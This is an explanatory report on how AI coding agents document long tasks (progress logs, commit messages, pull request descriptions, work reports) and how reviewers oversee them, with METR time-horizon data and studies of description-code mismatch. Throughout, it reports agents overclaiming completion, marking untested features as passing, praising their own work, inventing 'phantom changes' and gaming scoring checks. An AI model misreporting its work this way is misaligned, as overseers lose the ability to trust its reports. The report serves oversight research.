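# Agent-written handoff records and human oversight of long AI tasks

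## What are handoff records, and why do reviewers depend on them?

A handoff record is a text that an AI agent writes about its own work, either for a person who has to decide whether to accept the work or for another agent that has to continue it. Such records are most familiar from software development, where coding agents now work for hours and sometimes days while nobody watches. At the end, the agent leaves the changed code and an account of the changes in the form of short messages attached to each saved version, a progress log, and a final report.

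Reviewers often read an agent's account of its work instead of watching the work itself. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task, come back to a report, and use it to decide what to accept and what to investigate. Agents that resume the work in a later session depend on the same kind of text. If the text is wrong, a person may approve unfinished work, and the next agent may build on something that does not exist.

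### Agents, trajectories and context windows

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools might include a terminal for running commands and an editor for changing files. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the actions the model chooses. Course slides from UT Austin show that in each step of the loop, the model chooses an action, the harness checks it against its rules and passes it to the right tool, and the result (say, "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" from a run of tests) is added to the text the model reads before choosing its next action.

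The full sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory, also called its transcript. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it as

τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

Here u₀ is the user's request. Each of the k rounds contains the agent's messages m, its tool calls c and the observations o that the tools return. In the last message, m_final, the agent summarizes the work and the checks.

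A model can consider only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at once. This limit is its context window. Current windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some hold a million, but file contents and test output fill even these during a long task. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills, which developers call context rot.

Developers commonly use two methods to carry a task past the context limit. With compaction, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and omits redundant tool output. The agent also gets back the five files it opened most recently. With a context reset, a new agent starts with an empty context window and learns about the earlier work from what the previous agent wrote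 down. Both methods replace the task's history with text written by a model, and some of that history is lost.

### Commits, diffs and pull requests

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder in which a program called Git tracks changes. A commit is one saved set of changes. Willison's *Using Git with coding agents* describes it as a timestamped bundle of changes to one or more files, with a message about the changes and the author's name. A diff shows the lines that a change added or removed, much as a word processor shows tracked edits.

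New work normally happens on a branch, a parallel version of the project, so that unfinished changes do not disturb the main version. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, defines this in its glossary as a set of proposed changes that someone else accepts or rejects. Accepting the changes merges the branch into the main version. Coding agents can do all of this, including writing the commit messages and the description at the top of the pull request.

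### One long task, session by session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares a long task to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) made the same point: "every new context window is amnesia". Anthropic's example task was to build a clone of claude.ai, its chat website, from little more than that one-line request.

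With compaction alone, Claude Opus 4.5 failed at this kind of task in two ways. It tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it found undocumented, half-written code and had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that some features existed, and declare the job done.

The remedy was largely paperwork. In the first session the agent, working from a special prompt as an "initializer", prepares the ground for the others. It writes a list of everything the application should do, which for the clone came to more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and a mark that it does not yet pass. It also writes a setup script that starts the application, opens a progress file called claude-progress.txt, and makes an initial commit. Every later session then follows a routine, which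 ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) sets out in detail:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in and reads the progress file and the recent commit history.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that does not yet pass.
3. It runs the setup script and tries the application's basic function. For the clone, that meant starting a chat, sending a message and checking that a reply came back.
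4. It builds the one feature it picked.
5. It tests the feature in a browser, through a tool that clicks and types as a user would.
6. It commits the code with a descriptive message, marks the feature as passing and adds a summary to the progress file.

Then the session ends, and the next one starts from the files.

The third step exists because the notes might be wrong, and an agent that trusted them and went straight to a new feature could be building on a broken application. The "passing" mark in the sixth step needs similar caution because it is a claim by the agent that did the work. Before Anthropic told the agent to test in a browser, the agent tended to mark features as complete after narrower tests, even though they did not work for a user. Browser testing helped a good deal, but the tool could not detect the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them stayed buggier.

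Anthropic also tried to protect the feature list from the agents that used it. It told them in the prompt that removing or editing tests was unacceptable, and it stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. Outsiders can't easily judge how well all this worked because, as ZenML points out, Anthropic gave no completion rates, bug counts or comparisons with other methods.

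### What the 2026 design changed

In 2026 Anthropic described a successor with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application. An evaluator opens the running program, clicks through it and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator has to try again. In the first version, the generator worked in "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on the criteria for "done". One sprint, on a level editor for games, had 27 criteria.

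The developer used a separate evaluator mainly because agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Early evaluators were still too lenient. They found real faults, then justified approving the work anyway, and they graded reasonably only after several rewrites of their instructions. The developer then compared the three-agent design with a single agent on one request, a program for making retro video games. The single agent's result looked plausible, but the game characters did not respond to any key. The three agents produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison is little more than an illustration, because it covered one request and the person who built the harness judged the results.

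This design had a separate agent, rather than the builder, decide whether the work was complete. It also put the definition of success in writing before the work began. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both Anthropic staff members, add that the team had tried showing the builder's trajectory to the evaluator and preferred a structured handoff. An evaluator that reads the builder's reasoning may also adopt the builder's mistaken confidence.

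Meanwhile, the handoffs between sessions became less visible. Earlier models tended to wrap up work too soon as they neared what they believed was their context limit, which made resets necessary. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and let each agent run in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also dropped the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The agents still shared files, but they relied more on compaction summaries for continuity, and these are awkward for a person to inspect. One developer stopped relying on compaction because, on returning to a session, it was hard to see what the summary had kept, what it had dropped and which assumptions had survived (slhck.info, 2026).

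### Writers, readers and decisions

The records of a long task differ in who reads them and what the reader has to decide.

| Record | Writer | Main readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list or specification | Initializer or planner | Later agents, the person who ordered the work | What to build next, and whether anything remains |
| Design note or plan | The agent, before or during the work | Reviewers, later developers | Whether the approach is sound |
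| Progress log | Each working session | The next session | Where to resume, and what not to try again |
| Compaction summary | The model, near its context limit | The same agent afterwards | How to continue |
| Commit message | The agent that made the change | Reviewers, later developers and agents | Whether to inspect, keep or undo the change |
| Pull request description | The agent that proposes the change | Reviewers | Whether to merge |
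| Evaluator's findings | A separate agent | The generator | What to repair |
| Work report | The agent, at the end of a task or stage | The person or agent that delegated the work | Whether to accept it, question it or send it back |

Agents also send work reports to each other within a single task. A lead agent may delegate a search to a sub-agent, which can use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent is then in much the same position as a human manager, with a short account of work it did not see.

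A model composes every text in the table, whereas software captures the commands and results in a tool log as they occur. If two tests fail, the test program prints "2 failed" whether or not the agent mentions it later. Luo and colleagues use m for the composed messages and o for the captured observations. They suggest comparing the two, which can expose claims that go further than the recorded checks. However, captured logs include only what the agent ran, and a passing test is no evidence about cases it didn't cover.

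Many of the records that reviewers see are partly captured and partly composed by the agent. Git computes the diff, but the agent writes the commit message. Anyone with access can also reword old messages, combine commits or remove them, and agents are good at this, so Willison advises readers to treat a project's history as a "deliberately authored story" rather than a permanent record of events. Screenshots are captured, but the agent chooses which page to show and when. Even the session logs of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, contain the model's written reasoning alongside the tools it used. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each of the agent's commits would link to these logs, so reviewers can at least get from the composed message to the captured evidence in one click.

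### Why reviewers read the record

A link to an agent's trajectory helps only if someone follows it, and the trajectory is long and mostly dull. It includes the files the agent opened, pages of command output and code the agent later threw away. Google (2025) introduced its agent platform Antigravity with the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", arguing that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Antigravity's agents produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings for people to check at a glance.

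When Luo and colleagues gave AI reviewers the complete trajectories behind a set of code changes, the reviewers' reading commands returned only about 10% of the text. People read far more slowly, so they are unlikely to read a larger share of the trajectory from a task that ran all day.

The diff is shorter, but it shows only the outcome, not the alternatives the agent rejected, the assumptions it made, or the three times a test failed before it passed. Commit messages and reports can supply these details in a few lines, which makes them attractive to a reviewer with several agents' work waiting.

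In the talk with Wilson, Prabaker gives the opposite advice to people who build harnesses, telling them to read the whole trajectory line by line. A summary may identify a symptom but leave out the observation that made a wrong action look reasonable to the agent. The advice is sound for finding out why an agent failed, but it is hard to follow for every piece of work an agent delivers, especially as tasks get longer.

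A record that serves the next agent well can be a poor basis for a human decision. The next agent needs file names, commands, dead ends and the next step. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a timestamped log of what the agent tried and whether it worked, plus a running description of the project's structure. A person deciding whether to merge wants to know how the result compares with the request, what nobody has tested and what could go wrong. That person may not remember the project well enough to understand a list of files. The developer at slhck.info therefore keeps two texts. The detailed handoff document stays in the repository and includes a section of "undocumented gotchas" for the next agent. A short summary on a task board links to it, for a human who returns after two or three days and has forgotten why the work took that direction.

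### Faithful and complete

A reader can rely on a record when it is faithful and complete. It is faithful if what the agent did and observed supports each claim in it. It is complete if it contains what the reader needs for the decision at hand, including failures and unfinished work.

Take an invented case. A shop asks an agent to copy 10,000 customer addresses from an old database to a new one. The agent copies 9,940. The import program rejects the other 60 because they have no postcode. The agent then compares 500 of the copied addresses with the originals and finds no differences. It might write in its log:

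> Copied 9,940 addresses to the new database. Compared 500 with the originals; all match.

Every word of this is true, so the entry is faithful. For an agent whose next job is to design the address form, it may also be complete. For the shop's owner, who has to decide whether to delete the old database, it is incomplete, because it does not mention the 60 addresses that exist nowhere else. Suppose that the agent had written this instead:

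> Copied all addresses and compared each one with the original.

Both claims are false. The entry is an overclaim: it reports more work and more success than the trajectory supports.

Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or does not support it. If the agent had written that all the copies matched without comparing any, the claim would have been unfaithful even if it happened to be true. They also judge faithfulness separately from success at the task, since an agent can accurately report that it did not finish, or finish and misreport the result. In one of their cases, an agent correctly created four new to-do files, then reported 14 pending items when the folder held ten.

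A reviewer can test whether a record is faithful by taking a sentence from it and looking for support in the trajectory. Completeness needs a different check, because there is no sentence in the record about what was omitted. The first log entry leaves out the 60 rejected addresses, and an owner who does not remember that there were originally 10,000 addresses has no reason to look for them.

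## How fast is the length of agents' tasks growing?

A handoff record of a few paragraphs can cover an afternoon spent copying addresses, but it has to leave out nearly everything if the agent has done a month's worth of programming. Since March 2025, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has measured how quickly the tasks agents can complete are getting longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's metric, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

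Task length seemed a natural measure because of how agents fail. In its announcement of the paper, METR observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR also reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours rather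 than five.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task usually has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent doing such work depends heavily on its own notes once the early steps have left its context window.

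METR runs each agent six times on every task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and people and other models check the runs for agents that gamed the scoring program. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human t hours. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is

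h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

An 80% chance means odds of four to one. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, which gives

h₈₀ = h₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β)

For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, because 1.386 / 0.6 is 2.31, 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5, and 40 / 5 is 8. The agent would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert a working week, and about four times in five on tasks that take a working day. On an 80-hour task, its chance of success would be about 35%.

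The 80% horizon depends heavily on β. If β were 0.4, the same 40-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of only 3.6 hours. METR (2026) warns in a note on the method's limitations that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because one curve with two parameters has to fit all the results. If an agent improves on very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not become worse at any task.

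A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are all close to its 50% horizon in length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer who knows only that a task was "within the horizon" therefore knows little about whether the agent succeeded at that particular task.

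### From seven months to 3.6

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it replaced the underlying tasks with a new set called Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times METR calculated with each set, and the yearly growth implied by the newer doubling times.

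| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17 times |

The newer figure for the whole period still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. Both columns show faster growth in recent years, but the difference between them shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the measured growth faster.

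METR's measurements were already weakest for long tasks, because it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest and estimated the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12 hours literally but thought the forecast already looked much too conservative. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly every task in METR's set. To find the point where an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of them.

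When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. For the next half a year, the best-known measure of task length was reliable only up to about two working days.

In the next update, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original. Even before this update, one estimate was that time horizons on METR's tasks were growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 months. If they doubled every seven months, they would grow a little more than threefold a year.

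If an agent's horizon were 40 hours today, at tenfold annual growth it would reach 400 hours, or ten working weeks, in a year. This example is not a forecast. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is consistent with METR's January figures, since it falls between the 131 days for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024.

### Work that is hard to score

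All these doubling times depend on tasks whose results someone can check. The November update also covered work that needs judgment, where progress is much less clear. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own grades were less harsh. It rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

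A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a program can calculate the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

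Data from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real-world tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret the gap.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's internal data and similar data from Google. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concluded that the famous charts badly mislead people about what agents can do.

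The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than a METR measurement. The comparison also uses 80% horizons, which are sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. A colleague setting a task usually takes for granted what everybody on the team knows, whereas METR writes its tasks so that an outsider could do them. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, and reports that agents do worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program scores it.

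Still, the records in this report mostly come from the kind of work OpenAI and Google measured, so their lower figures are the better guide to how often a long task will be finished when the agent hands it over. This work also gives the reviewer less to check against. When a program can score the result, the reviewer can run it and rely less on the agent's description, but no program can test the choice of a research direction, so the reviewer has to rely more on the agent's account of why it chose that direction.

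### How well the trend holds up

Two statisticians at Berkeley, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, looked at the assumption behind METR's straight line. The formula treats every doubling of human time as the same step up in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the term log₂ t with a flexible curve and let the data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs determine its shape:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

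The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AIs, and is the same for every AI. A second version of the model also allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, and for families of similar tasks that an AI tends to pass or fail together. On data held back from the fitting, this approach predicted success better than METR's.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. A small improvement can therefore raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, requires a much larger improvement.

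This matters most for the middle of METR's chart. In Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has one of 60 minutes. The models between these two crossed the flat stretch, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may have required little improvement in ability. The best models of 2026 are well past that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The curves are fitted without using release dates, so the trend is not built into the method.

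*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, examines how errors in the human times would affect METR's results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from a handful of attempts or from a guess. Carrying this uncertainty through the whole calculation made the confidence intervals around the horizons 14% wider. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

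The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that is the same for all tasks would not affect it, because if METR's contractors always take twice as long as the right people would, every horizon on the chart is doubled and the time between doublings stays the same. An error that changes with task length could distort the trend. If METR had found stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

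In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The mistake had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and correcting it reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) warned in a research note that results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as models approached the top of the task set.

The past rate of growth is therefore much better established than the horizon of any particular model. The future rate is less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. They matched past growth about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Anyone planning next year's reviews has good reason to expect longer tasks, but the tenfold figure is one of several extrapolations consistent with the same data.

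### Difficulty and running time

A horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a human, and the agent's own working time does not enter the calculation. METR says on its own page that a 16-hour horizon does not mean the agent can work alone for 16 hours, though people often read it that way.

Agents are typically several times faster than humans at tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, look up less and often write in one go what a person would build up step by step. METR does not publish exact running times because these vary greatly with the harness and the company hosting the model. If an agent worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight. Someone who started it in the morning would by evening have a week of expert work to judge.

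An agent can also run all night on an easy task because it is waiting for a slow program to finish or working through many small problems one after another. Its record might then cover many hours but very few decisions. The internal figures from OpenAI and Google that Naam cites are also horizons, so they do not show how long agents run unattended. For a reviewer, human time is arguably more useful than running time because it is closer to the amount of work the record has to explain.

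*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses tens of thousands of METR's individual runs, argues that horizon curves also can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, because they compare short tasks with different, longer ones.

Two agents can both have a 50% time horizon of ten hours but fail in different ways. One might run about a 7% risk of a fatal mistake in every hour, so a reviewer would have reason to suspect every hour of its log equally. The other might be unable to do half of all ten-hour tasks and have no trouble with the rest, so a reviewer would do better to ask whether it could do the task at all.

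Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these cases apart, because the second agent would always pass or always fail, while the first would sometimes pass and sometimes fail. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always solved a third, never solved a third and had mixed results on the rest, which suggests that real agents combine both patterns. The paper also shows that correlations between repeated runs can bias the estimate. A reviewer, however, normally has only one run and the agent's record of it.

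## Do commit messages and pull request descriptions match the code?

Descriptions of code changes are among the easiest records to check, because a reviewer can compare them with the diff. Suppose an agent describes a pull request as "Reject passwords shorter than 12 characters on the sign-up and reset pages." If the diff changes only the sign-up page, the agent has described a change it didn't make. If the diff also removes a check on email addresses, the description is incomplete. An agent can also misstate the scope of a change, for instance by calling a rewrite of 40 files a small cleanup. Or it can misstate the purpose, by presenting a change that locks out some users as a refactoring (a reorganisation of code that doesn't change its behaviour). Researchers call all of these message-code inconsistency.

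### How often descriptions and diffs disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between message and code in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and all had been merged or rejected. Two of the researchers read 600 and labelled each aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed closely (κ = 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

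For the full set they used a formula:

s = 0.3 s_scope + 0.4 s_files + 0.3 s_task

Here s_scope compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed, and s_files checks whether the kinds of file the agent mentions, such as tests, appear in the diff. The last term, s_task, compares the wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted a pull request as highly inconsistent if s was below 0.61, the cut-off that best reproduced the human labels.

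By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent. The true share is probably higher, because in the labelled sample the formula missed 45% of the pull requests that annotators judged misaligned. Of those it flagged, 26% were false alarms. The formula can detect that an agent mentions tests when the diff contains no test file, but not that a new test checks the wrong function.

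The annotators also sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned pull requests into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it had not made ("phantom changes"). In 22.0% it understated the scope by leaving out significant changes, and in 18.8% it left placeholder or boilerplate text. Phantom changes made up 74% of GitHub Copilot's cases, while the agent Cursor mostly understated the scope.

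### Mismatches and rejected pull requests

Developers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The inconsistent ones that they did merge took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The figures for each agent suggest that these differences have some explanation other than reviewers noticing bad descriptions and penalizing them.

| Agent | Pull requests | Highly inconsistent | Accepted, if inconsistent | Accepted, otherwise |
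|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% (one of two) | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Copilot produced 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and developers merged eight of those 234. Excluding Copilot's pull requests, the acceptance rate is about 62% for inconsistent pull requests and 82% for consistent ones, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20.

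Many of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished. The paper advises reviewers to look for empty diffs, "WIP" (work in progress) tags and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". An agent that opens a pull request and then fails leaves a description of the work it planned but little or no code. A maintainer would close that pull request however well the agent had described it, so the failed run would explain both the mismatch and the rejection. Inconsistent pull requests also drew slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, though one would expect more if reviewers were disputing false claims.

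Gong and colleagues found that the association persisted after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But they had no measure of whether the agent's run had failed, and they say their study can't establish cause.

The difference in merge times is even less certain. The 115 merged inconsistent pull requests took 55.8 hours on average, but the 112 included in the breakdown by agent took only about 34. The other three must have averaged about five weeks. For Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, the inconsistent pull requests merged faster than the rest, but these three agents had only 14 between them.

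Other work on agents' pull requests also suggests caution in interpreting rejections. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) included a manual inspection of 717 cases and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections and no visible reason in 33.1%. Acceptance doesn't show that the text was good, either. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex had a high acceptance rate but the lowest share of commit messages that a classifier rated as high quality.

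### Similar text and true text

Two other studies from January 2026 used AIDev to ask whether agents describe their changes better or worse than people do. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

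cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. With CodeBERT, a model trained on both code and ordinary language, descriptions and diffs had an average similarity of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for humans. A measure based on shared words gave only 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for humans.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, concluded that agents describe individual commits precisely but struggle to combine them into a coherent summary of the pull request. To assess commits, they had a separate model write a message from each diff and compared it with the real message. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for humans. To assess pull requests, they compared each description with the messages of the commits inside it, and agents scored 0.86 and humans 0.88.

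The two results are compatible because Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions with code, while Pham and Ghaleb's figures for whole pull requests compare descriptions with commit messages. By the second measure, an agent would score well if it repeated a false statement from its commit message in the description, and would lose points if it added useful context. The gap of 0.02 is also small, and at least half of the agents' pull requests contained a single commit, so their descriptions did not have to combine several messages.

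The 0.94 figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. The lowest CodeBERT score for any of the 24,014 agent pull requests was 0.72, so even the worst match looks fairly good on this scale. Ogenrwot and Businge report no scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, which would have shown how high a description can score when it doesn't match the code. They also studied only merged pull requests, whereas 291 of the 406 inconsistent ones that Gong and colleagues found were never merged.

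Even a well-calibrated similarity score can miss a false claim:

> Description: Reject passwords shorter than 12 characters.
> Code: `if len(password) > 12: reject(password)`

The code rejects long passwords, which is the opposite of what the agent wrote. But the two lines are close in topic, because both are about rejecting passwords, their length and the number 12.

Cosine similarity between word counts shows the problem. A correct description would be "Reject passwords longer than 12 characters", which shares five of its six words with the false description, giving a cosine of 5/6, or 0.83. Another correct description, "Passwords may have at most 12 characters", shares only three words with the first correct one, giving a cosine of 3/√(6 × 7), or 0.46. By this measure, the false description is much closer to the first correct one than a correct paraphrase is. Embedding models recognise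 paraphrases better than word counts do, but they compress the whole text into one vector, so one wrong word in a 200-word description may barely change it.

Gong and colleagues tried using an embedding model to detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and in the labelled sample only about 8% of its flags were correct.

### Invented content in commit messages

*Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) includes a real error of the same kind. A model wrote the commit message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". The product, file and number were right, but the new code applied to versions *below* 3.

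Liu and colleagues had three models write messages for real diffs and checked 268 messages from each by hand. Between 14% and 22% contained hallucinations, mostly statements that conflicted with the code. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and were given only the diff. Today's coding agents are far more capable and can also draw on the task's history, so these rates are a poor guide to how often those agents make such mistakes. The study is more useful on how to detect hallucinations. Similarity between message and code separated hallucinated messages from sound ones with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Combining several signals, including the models' confidence in their own words, raised the AUC to 0.75.

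Long diffs can cause errors too. *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) found that when ChatGPT wrote messages for long and varied diffs, it tended to focus on only some parts, usually the beginning, and could miss the main change. In *CoRaCMG* (2025), models given earlier commits as examples also sometimes copied issue numbers or class names from them into the new message.

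Agents also write much longer commit messages than people. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), the typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories. Longer messages give the reviewer more claims to check, but not necessarily more information. *Lore* (2026) argues that an agent's message typically just summarizes, with some loss of detail, a diff the reviewer already has.

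Human practice does not set a high standard for agents. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 records of developers' changes to reusable instructions for agents. The commit messages mentioned an average of 63.4% of the kinds of change in each patch, and 59.8% of the kinds they mentioned were not in the patch.

### Histories from long runs

AIDev contains mostly short pieces of work. Pham and Ghaleb's data covers agent pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and the median one had one commit and 90 changed lines. Later studies cover much longer histories, but they examine who made the commits and how the work fits together rather than whether each message is true.

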